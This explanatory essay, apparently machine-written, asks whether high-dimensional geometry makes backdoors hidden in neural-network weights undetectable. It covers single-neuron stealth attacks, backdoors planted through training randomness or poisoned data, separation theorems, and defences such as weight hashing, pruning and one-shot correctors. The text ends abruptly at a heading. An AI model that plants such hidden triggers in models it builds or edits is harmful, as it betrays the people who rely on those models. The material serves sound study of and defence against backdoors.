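# Does high-dimensional geometry make backdoors in model weights undetectable?

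## What a weight-level backdoor is and what undetectable means

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts until the program does its task well. A backdoor is a planted rule that makes the network misbehave when a secret trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The trigger can be one particular input, such as a photograph, or a feature that an attacker can add to many inputs, such as a small patch in a picture or an odd phrase in a text. A backdoor is weight-level if the parameters themselves contain the rule, whether someone edited them directly or shaped them through training.

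Most people who use a large network did not train it. They download the parameters or pay a company for them, and they receive millions or billions of numbers that nobody can check by eye. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first backdoor poisoning attack, BadNets, to 2017, and researchers have been developing attacks and detectors in response to each other ever since. Theorists have since used high-dimensional geometry to prove that an attacker can make a trigger so specific that ordinary testing will almost never activate it. Other proofs, several of them based on cryptography, show that an attacker can hide the change from someone who reads every parameter.

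### A backdoor small enough to check by hand

Each layer of a network takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by weights, adds numbers called biases, and passes the results through a simple fixed function. The weights and biases are the network's parameters. The list of numbers that represents an input at a given layer is that input's feature vector, and the space of all such lists is the latent space.

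*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. Suppose a late layer of this classifier represents each application by three features, each a number between −1 and 1, and the bank approves the loan if a score computed from them is above zero. The company adds one neuron, a unit that computes a single number. The neuron multiplies the three features by 1, −1 and 1, adds the products, subtracts 2.5, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The classifier then adds 50 times this output to the score.

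An ordinary application with features (0.4, 0.2, −0.1) gives a sum of 0.1, far below 2.5, so the neuron outputs zero and the score does not change. An application with the trigger features (0.9, −0.9, 0.9) gives 2.7, so the neuron outputs 0.2 and the score rises by 10. The bank then approves the loan almost regardless of the rest of the application, which is the planted behaviour.

If honest applications were spread evenly over the possible values, one in 384 would activate the neuron by accident. This fraction is the activation probability, the chance that an input drawn from a stated distribution triggers the backdoor. Clean accuracy, meaning accuracy on inputs without the trigger, barely changes, while the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behaviour, is close to 100 percent. A careful attacker would want an activation probability lower than one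 in 384. The geometric theorems concern how this probability changes when the number of features grows from three to several hundred.

### How the rule gets into the weights

The company in the example edited the network directly. In *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks*, Tyukin, Higham and colleagues (2021) analyse this kind of attack, in which the attacker adds or alters a single neuron of the same form and does not retrain the network. Their attacker is either a disgruntled member of a development team or someone who changes a model before others download it from a public repository. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) examines whether a general-purpose language model can write such an edit from a plain-language instruction, in which case the attacker would not need a specialist.

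An attacker who can change only the training data can still put a backdoor in the weights without editing them directly. In BadNets, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels, and the classifier learnt to associate the patch with the false label. According to *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), later training on a new task easily overwrites such backdoors, while those made by manipulating the weights directly last longer.

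Training also uses random numbers, mainly to set the initial weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a malicious trainer can plant a backdoor by changing only how these numbers are drawn, while running the agreed program on the agreed data. A bank that demanded proof of an honest computation could therefore get a valid proof and still receive a backdoored model, unless it also checked where the random numbers came from. The result covers shallow networks whose random first layer is left untrained. Ordinary training adjusts every layer, so the 2022 paper presents the result as a proof of concept.

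### What the defender can see

A customer of an online service usually has black-box access, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs. Some defenders can also record activations, the feature vectors that the layers produce while the model runs. A defender with white-box access can read every parameter and run the model.

The best-placed defender has all the weights and a reference copy known to be clean. If the reference is a copy of the same model, comparing the two number by number exposes any edit. If it is only the base model that someone later trained into the product, the comparison also shows every legitimate change, and the defender has to separate the planted changes from the rest. If the backdoor came in with the starting values, the defender may have nothing to compare against, because an honest rerun of the training draws different random numbers and ends at different weights.

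Whether a backdoor can be detected depends on the defender's level of access. As a simple first example, Goldwasser and colleagues describe a network with an added part that checks the input for a secret pattern of n bits. A given input matches by accident with probability 2^−n, or about one in a billion when n = 30, so a defender who can only send queries will not find the backdoor, but one who inspects the network's structure can see the added part.

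### The distinguishing game

"Undetectable" has an exact meaning only against a comparison, and the comparison is with an honest training algorithm. Someone tosses a fair coin. On heads they run the honest algorithm, on tails the backdooring one, and they give the defender the resulting model at whatever level of access the definition allows. The defender's test then either flags the model or passes it. Its distinguishing advantage is

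|Pr(test flags a backdoored model) − Pr(test flags an honest model)|.

A test that flags 60 percent of backdoored models and 10 percent of clean ones has an advantage of 0.5 and is right three times out of four. A test that flags every model catches every backdoor but has an advantage of zero, because it also flags every clean model.

How well could any test do? Write ρ₀ for the probability density of honest models and ρ₁ for that of backdoored ones. The total variation distance between them is

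d = ½ ∫ |ρ₁(x) − ρ₀(x)| dx,

and it equals the largest advantage that any test can reach, however slow or ingenious. Suppose that training can end in only three models, A, B and C. Honest training produces them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and backdoored training with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The gaps are 0.1, 0 and 0.1, and half their sum is 0.1. No test beats the one that flags C alone, which catches 30 percent of backdoored models, accuses 20 percent of honest ones and so has an advantage of 0.1.

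A backdoor is statistically undetectable if this distance is small, so that no test has more than a small advantage, however much computation it uses. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa's *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) shows how to plant such a backdoor in the first layer of a certain class of networks, even when the defender can read all the weights. Testing clean accuracy is subject to the same limit. If honest training yields a 99 percent accurate model and the distance is ε, the backdoored model is at least 99 percent minus ε accurate.

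Computational undetectability restricts the defender to tests that run in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It also needs a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that some mathematical problem has no fast solution. The hidden direction that Goldwasser and colleagues plant in random weights is an example, because an efficient test that found it would also solve lattice problems on which new encryption standards rest. Goldwasser and colleagues also set a stricter limit on the defender's advantage than Bogdanov and colleagues, who require only that it tend to zero as the network grows. They require it to be negligible, which means eventually smaller than one over any polynomial.

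Many attack papers use "undetectable" in a much weaker sense, meaning only that the tested detectors missed the backdoor. "Empirically undetected" is a better term for this. Bogdanov and colleagues put a 2026 latent-space attack on image classifiers in this category. The attack reportedly withstood several defences applied after training, but a new detector can overturn a result like that. A proof doesn't have this weakness, but it holds only for a specific training algorithm, mostly one simpler than those used in practice.

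### Four tasks that go by the name of detection

The distinguishing game describes one task, flagging a model as backdoored before anyone uses it. Defenders have other tasks too. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) grouped the defences known at the time roughly by task: inspecting a model offline, inspecting inputs as they arrive, removing a backdoor blindly, and removing it once the trigger is known.

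A defender can sometimes tell easily that a model has a backdoor and still be unable to recover the trigger. In another construction from the 2022 paper, the trigger is a valid digital signature, so someone reading the network may well spot the signature check but be unable to produce a triggering input without forging a signature. With the planted first layer of Bogdanov and colleagues, by contrast, a defender with unlimited computing power could find the trigger by exhaustive search. But finding it would be poor evidence that anyone had planted it, because honest networks of the same design contain inputs with the same property.

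In run-time detection, the defender tries to flag a triggering input when it arrives. The defender doesn't have to search for the trigger, because the attacker must submit it to use the backdoor. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, model this as a game. The attacker picks a distribution of inputs and an original function f. A trigger x* is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker responds with a backdoored function f* that disagrees with f at x* but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to tell which.

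The random draw of x* is essential because it prevents the attacker from tailoring f to x*. For example, some functions output 1 at a single input and 0 everywhere else. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could start from the function that outputs 1 at x* and "backdoor" it by moving the 1 to a random input. Whether or not the function was backdoored, the defender would then see a random function of this type and an unrelated random input, so they couldn't distinguish the two cases. With the random draw, the defender's chances depend on how rich a family of functions the attacker may choose from.

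Removing a backdoor does not require finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there were none. In their example, a tax authority buys a fraud-screening model, and the model's maker secretly sells tax evaders a small change of address format that gets any return accepted. The authority could wrap the model in a procedure that neutralises any such backdoor without learning whether one exists. The method assumes nothing about the model beyond what the buyer can verify, but it requires the correct answers to follow a fairly simple mathematical pattern, such as one close to a linear function.

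### What a million clean tests prove

The most obvious check is to run the model on many inputs and look at the outputs. If each input activates the backdoor with probability p, independently of the others, then N inputs activate it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N, and Np times on average.

| Activation probability p | Expected hits in a million tests | Chance of at least one hit | Tests needed for a 95% chance |
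|---|---|---|---|
| 1/384 (the loan example) | 2,604 | practically certain | about 1,150 |
| 10^−4 | 100 | practically certain | about 30,000 |
| 10^−6 | 1 | 63% | about 3 million |
| 10^−9 | 0.001 | 0.1% | about 3 billion |

If each independent test has probability p = 10^−4 of triggering the backdoor, a million tests will all miss it with probability about 4 × 10^−44, but that rises to about 0.999 if p = 10^−9.

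The same formula shows how much a defender can conclude from N tests without a hit. Setting (1 − p)^N equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/N, so the defender can say with 95 percent confidence only that p is below about 3/N. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported operations without complications. For a million tests the bound is three in a million, which is 3,000 times too high to rule out a backdoor with p = 10^−9. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports an upper limit of 5.3 in a million on the failure rate of language models that made no error in a million evaluations on mathematics problems. This limit is higher than 3/N because it matches a 99 percent interval.

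Better sampling methods can improve on this for some rare failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers with as few as 200 evaluations. Its method moves in stages from inputs that produce somewhat long answers to inputs that produce longer ones, then multiplies the conditional probabilities. This works because length comes in degrees, whereas the neuron in the loan example outputs exactly zero until its threshold, so an application that almost triggers it looks like any other from outside. Searches can miss even natural failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that one method of searching over inputs often finds no triggering input for the rarest targets and so estimates their probability as zero.

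The probability p also depends on the distribution of inputs as well as on the model. Eshra and colleagues found that their estimates varied substantially when they changed the distribution of prompts. An accidental failure with p = 10^−9 occurs about once in a billion requests, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, consider reason enough to worry about widely used models. An attacker does not draw inputs at random, and can cause a planted failure at any time by sending the trigger.

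High-dimensional geometry affects detection through p. If an attacker can push p to 10^−9 or far lower without knowing which tests the defender will run, no feasible number of tests will help a defender who can only send random queries. A small p does not by itself stop a defender who reads the weights, holds a clean copy of the model or has the triggering input. The question is therefore which of the four tasks geometry makes infeasible, and for which defenders.

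## Why a random point in high dimensions is easy to single out

In the loan example, which has only three features, the region around the trigger takes up a noticeable share of the space, and the neuron responds to one ordinary application in 384. With several hundred features, that share becomes tiny because of what mathematicians call concentration of measure.

### Where the volume of a ball lies

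Shrinking an n-dimensional ball to a fraction r of its radius multiplies its volume by r^n. A ball with 90 percent of the original radius therefore holds 73 percent of the original volume in 3 dimensions, 4 percent in 30 and less than a billionth in 200. So a point picked uniformly at random from a 200-dimensional ball almost certainly lies in the outermost tenth of the radius.

In high dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed direction. The inner product of two vectors, written ⟨x, y⟩, is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. For vectors of length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them, so an inner product of zero means they are perpendicular. If x has length 1 and a random direction, the squares of its n coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n in size. The choice of axes is arbitrary, so ⟨x, y⟩ is typically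 just as small for any fixed y of length 1.

Gorban and Tyukin (2018), in *Blessing of dimensionality*, give the bound

Pr(|⟨x, y⟩| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/2).

In 2,000 dimensions, the probability that the angle between two random directions falls outside 78 to 102 degrees is below 10^−17. At most 2,000 directions can all be exactly perpendicular to each other, but among 48 million random directions, there is a 99 percent probability that every pair forms an angle within that range.

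### The M·2^−n bound

Let y be the feature vector of an ordinary input, fixed somewhere in a ball of radius 1, and let x be the trigger's feature vector, which someone draws evenly at random from the same ball. The test

⟨x, y⟩ < ⟨x, x⟩

separates the two. Geometrically, it takes the plane that passes through x at right angles to the line from the centre, and checks that y lies on the centre's side. A single neuron can compute this test by using the coordinates of x as its weights and ⟨x, x⟩ as its threshold. The loan neuron has weights (1, −1, 1), for which ⟨x, x⟩ is 3, and its threshold is slightly lower, at 2.5, so that it also responds to points near the trigger.

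The test fails when ⟨x, x⟩ − ⟨x, y⟩ ≤ 0. Adding |y|²/4 to both sides completes the square:

|x − y/2|² ≤ |y|²/4.

So the test fails only if x lies in a ball of radius |y|/2, centred halfway between the origin and y. Since |y| is at most 1, this ball has at most half the radius of the whole one and fills at most 2^−n of its volume. With M fixed points there are M such balls, and even if none of them overlap they fill at most M times that share. Therefore

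Pr(x is not separated from all M points) ≤ M·2^−n.

Gorban, Golubkov and colleagues (2018), in *Correction of AI systems by linear discriminants*, prove this in a more general form, with the stricter test ⟨x, y⟩ ≤ α⟨x, x⟩ for some α between ½ and 1. Setting α below 1 leaves a margin between the trigger and the ordinary points, but the balls to avoid can then have radius 1/(2α), which raises the bound to M/(2α)^n. The table gives the bounds for a million ordinary points. Its last column covers the case where x and the ordinary points are all drawn independently from a standard normal distribution.

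| Dimensions n | Ball, no margin (M·2^−n) | Ball, α = 0.8 | Normal distribution, no margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9 × 10^−4 | 0.75 | no guarantee |
| 50 | 9 × 10^−10 | 6 × 10^−5 | 0.002 |
| 200 | 6 × 10^−55 | 1.5 × 10^−35 | 3 × 10^−26 |

Below 20 dimensions even the first column would be empty, because 2^20 is only about a million.

The proof assumes only that the choice of the M points did not depend on x. The points may form tight clusters, or a defender may have picked them carefully. If a defender prepares a million test inputs and the attacker then draws x uniformly from a 200-dimensional ball, the chance that any of the tests sets off the backdoor is at most 6 × 10^−55.

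The loan example gives a similar result with the roles reversed, since the trigger is fixed and the applications are random. Suppose the classifier had 200 features instead of three, and the neuron's threshold stayed at five sixths of the largest possible sum. The probability that a random application activates the neuron would then be below 10^−30, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent random numbers.

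### Which distributions allow it

Gorban and Tyukin (2017) showed in *Stochastic Separation Theorems* that if 2.7 million points are drawn uniformly at random from a 100-dimensional ball, then with 99 percent probability every one of them can be separated from all the others by a plane. Other mathematicians had already proved that such a plane exists for each point in such a set. Gorban and Tyukin added that the point's own coordinates define the plane, so nobody has to search for it.

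The figure of 2.7 million was very cautious. Grechuk, Gorban and Tyukin (2020), in *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds*, worked out the exact limit for the ball. The expected number of inseparable pairs is below δ if and only if

M < ½ + √(¼ + δ·2^(n+1)).

For n = 100 and δ = 0.01, this allows about 1.6 × 10^14 points. The exact limit for the normal distribution is only about 14 million, because a pair of normally distributed points fails with a probability of roughly 2^(−n/2) instead of 2^(−n). The same guarantee therefore requires about twice as many dimensions for normal data.

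Real feature vectors do not fill a ball evenly, so the general theorems use two weaker conditions. Points very far from the centre must be rare enough (no heavy tails), and no region of tiny volume may have a large probability. In the unit-ball version, the density of x may be up to C/r^n times the uniform density, where C is a constant and r lies between 1/(2α) and 1. The bound then becomes M·C/(2rα)^n.

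With n = 100, α = 0.8, r = 0.75 and C = 1, Grechuk and colleagues calculate that the density can reach 3 × 10^12 times the uniform density in places, and x is still separable from any 828,180 fixed points with 99 percent probability. Separating every point from every other is harder, and under the same conditions the guarantee covers only 910 points. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* (2021) raises this to 8.3 million points for r = 0.9, which limits the density to about 38,000 times the uniform density. The guarantee therefore depends heavily on how concentrated the data are, and nobody knows r in advance for the features of a real network.

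The condition on tails matters too. Grechuk and colleagues consider points whose coordinates are independent and have exponential tails, which thin out more slowly than those of a normal distribution. A single coordinate is occasionally so large that it outweighs all the others in the inner product, so the number of separable points grows only like exp(b√n) for some constant b. They show that this growth rate cannot be improved for such points.

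### Correcting errors with one linear unit

Gorban, Tyukin and their colleagues developed these theorems to repair AI systems. A deployed system makes mistakes, and retraining it is expensive and can introduce new ones. They wanted a simple corrector that preserves the system's existing skills, learns from a single example without repeated adjustment, and allows new fixes without undoing earlier ones.

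Their corrector sits outside the original system and consists of a linear unit that detects the situation in which the mistake occurred and a new decision for that situation. To build the unit, an engineer records a vector of the system's inputs, internal signals and outputs at the moment of the mistake, and many such vectors from correct operation. The engineer then subtracts the average, drops the directions in which the data hardly vary, and rescales the rest to equal variance. The test above then gives the separating plane.

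Gorban and Tyukin's 2018 review reports a trial that used vectors of 2,000 numbers and a neural network that detected pedestrians in images. A single linear unit removed several false detections without harming the network's performance. As more errors were assigned to that unit, it also began to reject correct detections.

A backdoor has the same two parts, a unit that detects one situation and a different decision for that situation. Grechuk and colleagues note that anyone who can repair a system in this way can also attack it. The single-neuron attack that Tyukin and colleagues analyse uses the same geometry.

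### What a defender can do with one example

The geometry is just as useful to a defender who has found one triggering input. Suppose the bank traces a bad loan to a particular application and can record the classifier's feature vectors. It can then compute that application's feature vector x and flag any later application whose vector y satisfies ⟨x, y⟩ > α⟨x, x⟩. If x meets the conditions of the theorem for an even distribution, then with 200 features and α = 0.8, the chance of any false alarm among a million ordinary applications is at most 1.5 × 10^−35. The bank can do this without finding the altered weights or retraining the model.

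One example is enough if the attacker reuses the same input or one with similar features. But a patch added to many pictures produces a group of feature vectors. Gorban and Tyukin give a theorem for such groups. If the vectors all point in broadly similar directions, one unit can separate them together, however many there are. If they are nearly perpendicular, the unit's threshold has to fall in proportion to 1/√m for a group of m vectors, so ordinary inputs will cross it more often.

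Near-orthogonality also helps the defender find the centre of such a group. *Demystification of Few-shot and One-shot Learning* (2021) uses it to estimate the centre of a cluster from a few observations. Each example deviates from the centre in its own direction. If these deviations are almost perpendicular, the length of their sum grows slowly, by Pythagoras' theorem, so the average of k examples is about √k times closer to the centre than a typical single example.

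None of this helps a defender who has no example of the trigger. A randomly guessed direction is almost perpendicular to the trigger's, so it reveals nothing about it. Searching a log of inputs for a point that a plane can isolate doesn't help either, because practically every ordinary point has this property in a high-dimensional set that satisfies the theorems. The defender has to obtain x, which the attacker knows from the start, from an incident or by some other method.

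### Where the assumptions fail

Pictures of the same thing have similar features, so real data form clusters. Gorban and colleagues measured how this affects separability, using 13,233 photographs of 5,749 famous people. FaceNet, a face-recognition network, represented each photograph by 128 numbers, which the researchers reduced to 57 and rescaled to vectors of length 1. If the photographs had been spread evenly over a sphere in 57 dimensions, the chance that a given one was inseparable from the rest at α = 0.8 would have been about 3 in 10 billion. But 29 percent were inseparable, nearly all of them only from other photographs of the same person. Just 37 photographs, or 0.3 percent of the total, were inseparable from a picture of somebody else. On average, pairs of photographs failed the test about as often as pairs of random points on a sphere in 16 dimensions.

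Gorban and colleagues recommend sorting such data into clusters first and applying the test within each cluster. *High-dimensional separability for one- and few-shot learning* proves theorems for clustered data. Random noise can also restore separability, but only in very high dimensions. According to Grechuk and colleagues, 100,000 arbitrary points become separable with near certainty in 1,000 dimensions if each moves randomly by up to half the ball's radius. If each moves by up to a tenth of the radius, the guarantee needs about 20,000 dimensions.

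*Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds* (2026) adds that images of one class lie on low-dimensional surfaces in feature space. It also states that the theorems describe separability within a single dataset and do not carry over directly to two different real datasets. A bound calculated for a defender's test images may therefore not hold for the images customers send.

Clusters are a bigger problem for someone correcting errors than for an attacker. A natural error is an ordinary input, so its feature vector probably lies in a cluster with many correct cases nearby. An attacker can choose a trigger far from every cluster. The theorem places no conditions on the ordinary points, but the attacker still needs an input that produces the chosen features, which the theorem does not guarantee.

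Dependence between x and the ordinary points can defeat the test in any number of dimensions. Grechuk and colleagues give an example that amounts to building x from y by keeping each coordinate with probability one half and setting the others to zero. The kept coordinates contribute equally to ⟨x, y⟩ and ⟨x, x⟩, and the zeros contribute to neither, so the two products are equal and the test always fails. The theorems allow some dependence, as long as x remains widely spread once the other points are known. An attacker who makes a trigger by slightly altering an ordinary picture may break this condition, because most of x then comes from that picture.

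The n in these formulas is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be much smaller than the length of the feature vector. Gorban, Makarov and Tyukin (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of small neural ensembles in high-dimensional brain*, point out that data on a straight line, a low-dimensional plane or a gently curving line are not high-dimensional, however many coordinates they have. Researchers can estimate the intrinsic dimension by comparing how often pairs of data points fail the test with how often random points in a ball or on a sphere do. If a layer outputs 4,096 numbers but x varies in only 16 dimensions, the bound for a million ordinary points is about 15, which guarantees nothing because a probability can never exceed 1.

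### Points in feature space and changes in the weights

The bound M·2^−n is the same whether the linear unit is a labelled corrector outside the network or an unmarked neuron inside it. A defender without a clean copy of the network would need to know whether the neuron's weights and threshold look different from those that honest training produces. The separation theorems do not answer this question, because they describe only where feature vectors lie, not how training sets the weights.

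## One neuron that responds to one image

A linear unit that isolates one feature vector becomes a backdoor when someone builds it into a network as an ordinary neuron. Tyukin, Higham and Gorban called this a stealth attack and proved a first bound on its success in *On Adversarial Examples and Stealth Attacks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020). Tyukin and colleagues extended the theory and tested it on image classifiers in *The Feasibility and Inevitability of Stealth Attacks* (posted in 2021, published in a journal in 2023).

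### The owner's secret test set

The owner of a classifier keeps a secret validation set of M inputs and the clean network's outputs for them, and reruns the inputs to check that nothing has changed. The attacker can alter the network but has never seen this set. An attacker who had the set could retrain a large network to reproduce the recorded outputs and misclassify the trigger.

Let Φ(u) be the feature vector of an input u at some layer, and let F be the rest of the network, which turns that vector into a score for one class. The attacker replaces F with F_a and chooses a trigger u′. The attack succeeds if

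|F(Φ(u)) − F_a(Φ(u))| ≤ ε for every u in the validation set, and

|F(Φ(u′)) − F_a(Φ(u′))| ≥ Δ.

The first condition keeps every score in the owner's test within ε of its old value. The second moves the trigger's score by at least Δ, which the attacker makes large enough to change the predicted class. Poisoning training data usually lowers accuracy on the owner's tests slightly, but here ε can be zero, in which case the altered network reproduces every recorded output.

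### Why one neuron is enough

We can choose units in which every validation input's feature vector has length at most 1. The attacker needs only a rough upper limit on these lengths. The trigger has feature vector x′. As in the loan example, the planted neuron uses a function called ReLU, so it outputs zero unless the inner product of its input with x′ exceeds a threshold. The network multiplies this output by a gain and adds the result to the score. The threshold is halfway between γ|x′|² and |x′|², where γ is slightly below 1 and sets the safety margin.

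Suppose γ = 0.9 and x′ has length 1/3. Then |x′|² is 0.111 and the threshold is 0.1056. If no validation vector has an inner product above 0.1 with x′, the neuron outputs zero throughout the owner's test. The trigger exceeds the threshold by 0.0056, which a gain of 9,000 multiplies to 50 points of score.

So the attack works whenever x′ is separable, with a margin, from M points that the attacker has never seen. In their 2020 paper, Tyukin and colleagues drew x′ uniformly from an n-dimensional ball, so by the separation theorem for the ball, the attack fails with probability at most M/(2γ)^n. With n = 200, M = 2,500 and γ = 0.9, this bound is 2 × 10^−48. To catch the attack by testing, an owner would need a validation set whose size grows exponentially with n.

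A trigger works in any number of dimensions if its features lie far enough outside the ball, because no vector inside the ball can then have a large enough inner product with x′. The theorems cover the harder case, where the trigger's features are no more extreme than ordinary ones.

### Finding an image with the right features

The attacker has to show the network an image, but there may be no image whose feature vector is the randomly drawn x′. Layers that end in ReLU, for example, never output negative numbers. Tyukin and colleagues therefore add a reachability condition. A set of feature vectors is υ-input reachable if, for every x in the set, some input u satisfies |Φ(u) − x| ≤ υ.

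In their Theorem 1, the attacker draws x evenly from a sphere of radius δ, where δ is at most 1, and then searches for an image whose feature vector x′ lies within a distance αδ of x. The number α is the relative error of the match, so α = 0.05 means a miss of up to 5 percent of x's length. (In the separation theorems above, α stood for the margin, which is γ here.) If the sphere is reachable with this accuracy, then

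Pr(success) ≥ 1 − M·S(β), with β = arccos(γ(1 − α)δ) + arcsin α.

Here S(β) is the share of an n-dimensional sphere that lies within an angle β of a fixed direction:

S(β) = Γ(n/2) / (√π · Γ((n − 1)/2)) · ∫₀^β sin^(n−2) θ dθ,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The theorem also requires γ(1 − α)δ > α, which keeps β below 90 degrees.

The proof bounds how many directions each validation point can rule out. A point in the unit ball can violate the margin only if the angle between it and x′ is less than arccos(γ|x′|). The attacker controls x but not x′. A matching error of α can turn the direction by at most arcsin α and shorten the vector to no less than (1 − α)δ. Each validation point therefore rules out at most a cap of angular radius β, and the proof adds up M such caps.

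With γ = 0.9, δ = 1/3 and a perfect match, β is 72.5 degrees. A cap that wide covers 35 percent of a sphere in 3 dimensions but only 0.00076 percent in 200 dimensions, so 2,500 validation points rule out at most 1.9 percent of directions. A 5 percent mismatch widens the cap by less than four degrees, but in 200 dimensions this makes its share of the sphere 47 times larger, which reduces the lower bound on the probability of success from 0.98 to 0.105.

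Theorem 2 gives the same bound for a trigger that resembles a chosen target image. The attacker measures feature vectors relative to the target's, so δ describes how far the trigger is from the target. A closer resemblance weakens the guarantee. With a perfect match in 200 dimensions, one validation point rules out less than 10^−72 of directions if δ = 1. If δ = 1/3, the figure is 7.6 millionths, and about 130,000 validation inputs are enough to make the bound vacuous.

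### When the validation set is a random sample

Theorem 1 holds for every validation set, including one chosen to cover as many directions as possible. Most owners take a random sample instead, which is the case Theorem 3 covers. It assumes that the feature vectors of the sample and of the target image lie in a ball of radius R/2. It also assumes that the vectors are not too concentrated in any part of this ball, so the probability that a vector falls in a smaller ball of radius r is at most C(2r/R)^n, which is C times the smaller ball's share of the volume.

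Tyukin and colleagues compare the two bounds for n = 200, M = 2,500, γ = 0.9, δ = 1/3 and C = 100.

| Matching error α | Success bound, any validation set (Theorem 1) | Success bound, random validation set (Theorem 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.956 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.990 |
| 0.10 | no guarantee | 0.886 |
| 0.15 | no guarantee | 0.533 |
| 0.20 | no guarantee | 0.148 |
| 0.30 | no guarantee | 0.0004 |

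Under the extra assumption, the attack can fail in two ways. The random direction may point too directly from the target towards the centre of the data, and the size of the validation set, M, hardly affects how often that happens. Otherwise, the attack fails only if a validation point falls in a small cap at the edge of the data's ball. Each point has probability at most C(1 − ρ²)^(n/2) of doing so, where ρ is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the direction. M multiplies only this second probability, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. A validation set that is large by the standard of Theorem 1 may therefore make almost no difference, an effect that Tyukin and colleagues call concentrational collapse.

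Theorem 3 also covers attackers who can vary the trigger's features in only a few directions. With five directions instead of 200, the bound at α = 0.01 drops from 0.999 to 0.669, but at α = 0.30 it rises from 0.0004 to 0.326. At α = 0.30, the proof requires a direction at least 103 degrees away from the centre of the data. About a third of random directions meet this condition in five dimensions, but almost none do in 200, because nearly all directions there lie within 12 degrees of perpendicular.

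The crowding assumption is strong. With C = 100 and n = 200, it allows a ball of half the data's radius to contain at most 6 × 10^−59 of the probability. Any tight cluster of similar pictures breaks this limit, and real image features form such clusters. The attack may still succeed on clustered data, but Theorem 3 no longer guarantees it.

### Experiments on image classifiers

Tyukin and colleagues trained a residual network, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes. It reached 87.56 percent accuracy. They then made 20 attacks, each adding one neuron that received 128 features from a late layer. Each trigger started from a darkened test picture, and 1,000 random training pictures served as the owner's secret set. An attack counted as a success only if the added neuron output exactly zero on all 1,000. Thirteen of the 20 succeeded,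 with triggers that looked very similar to the original pictures.

This is better than the theory can explain. The average picture activated only about 9 of the 128 features. In nine dimensions, with the δ of 0.5 used here, one validation picture can rule out a tenth of all directions even if the match is perfect, so Theorem 1 gives no guarantee for 1,000 pictures.

The other experiments used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a smaller network, 200 features and about 2,475 validation images. All 20 attacks with an added neuron succeeded. When the researchers instead replaced a little-used neuron, which leaves the shape of the network unchanged, 17 of 20 attacks succeeded. The MNIST triggers looked noticeably different from their targets but were still recognisable. In many cases the clean network gave the trigger the same label as its target, so in those cases the planted neuron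 caused the misclassification.

When the attackers could vary the features in only 30 to 39 directions, success fell to 10 of 20 with an added neuron and 8 of 20 with a replaced one. Doubling δ to 2/3 restored the original rates. The theorems predict the direction of both changes, but not the success rates themselves. The matching error α ranged from 0.18 to 0.44 in the main MNIST trials. In the first trial, each validation image could rule out 16 percent of directions, so seven images made the bound in Theorem 1 vacuous. The proof adds up these caps of excluded directions as if they never overlapped, but the caps of similar images overlap heavily.

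Replacement works because large networks have spare neurons. In the CIFAR-10 network, the researchers could remove any one of 85 neurons in a layer of 128 without changing any answers on the validation set. They also trained 100 networks to classify digits at each of several layer widths. Removing the neuron with the weakest outgoing connections changed nothing in over 90 percent of networks with 400 neurons in the layer, and in over 60 percent of those with 10.

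Twenty successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14 percent. The trials also do not show that the activation probability is extremely small. If a neuron does not activate on any of 2,475 images, we can conclude only that this probability is below about 0.12 percent, by the 3/N rule.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Staining and locking computer vision models without retraining*, put the same kind of neuron into larger networks as a watermark that lets owners recognise a stolen model. They planted randomly chosen detectors in two standard image classifiers, two object detectors and a vision transformer, and no ordinary image activated a detector more strongly than its trigger did. They also proved a new bound on false alarms, which they say applies to stealth attacks too. The bound requires only the mean and total variance of the features, so it holds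 even when the features form clusters, but it shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of exponentially.

### The proposed safeguards

Tyukin and colleagues recommend making networks deeper and narrower, because attacks become exponentially more likely to succeed as n grows. The CIFAR-10 result suggests this defense has limits, since most attacks there succeeded with very few active features. Tyukin and colleagues also suggest obscuring the gradients that guide the search for triggers, so that finding one takes more computation, though they concede that this may not always stop an attacker.

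Another proposal is to prune redundant neurons before sharing a model, which leaves an attacker fewer idle neurons to replace. Pruning a model after receiving it may also remove the attack, because a neuron that is inactive on all ordinary inputs looks redundant. Sutton and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their watermarks and avoid it in a second version, which adds the detector's weights to those of a working neuron.

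Finally, the owner can compute a hash of the parameters, a short fingerprint that changes if any weight changes, and check it while the model runs. Of the four safeguards, only this one catches every later edit, whatever its geometry. It requires a hash from a clean copy, so it cannot help a buyer whose model already contained the neuron when it arrived.

### How far "inevitability" reaches

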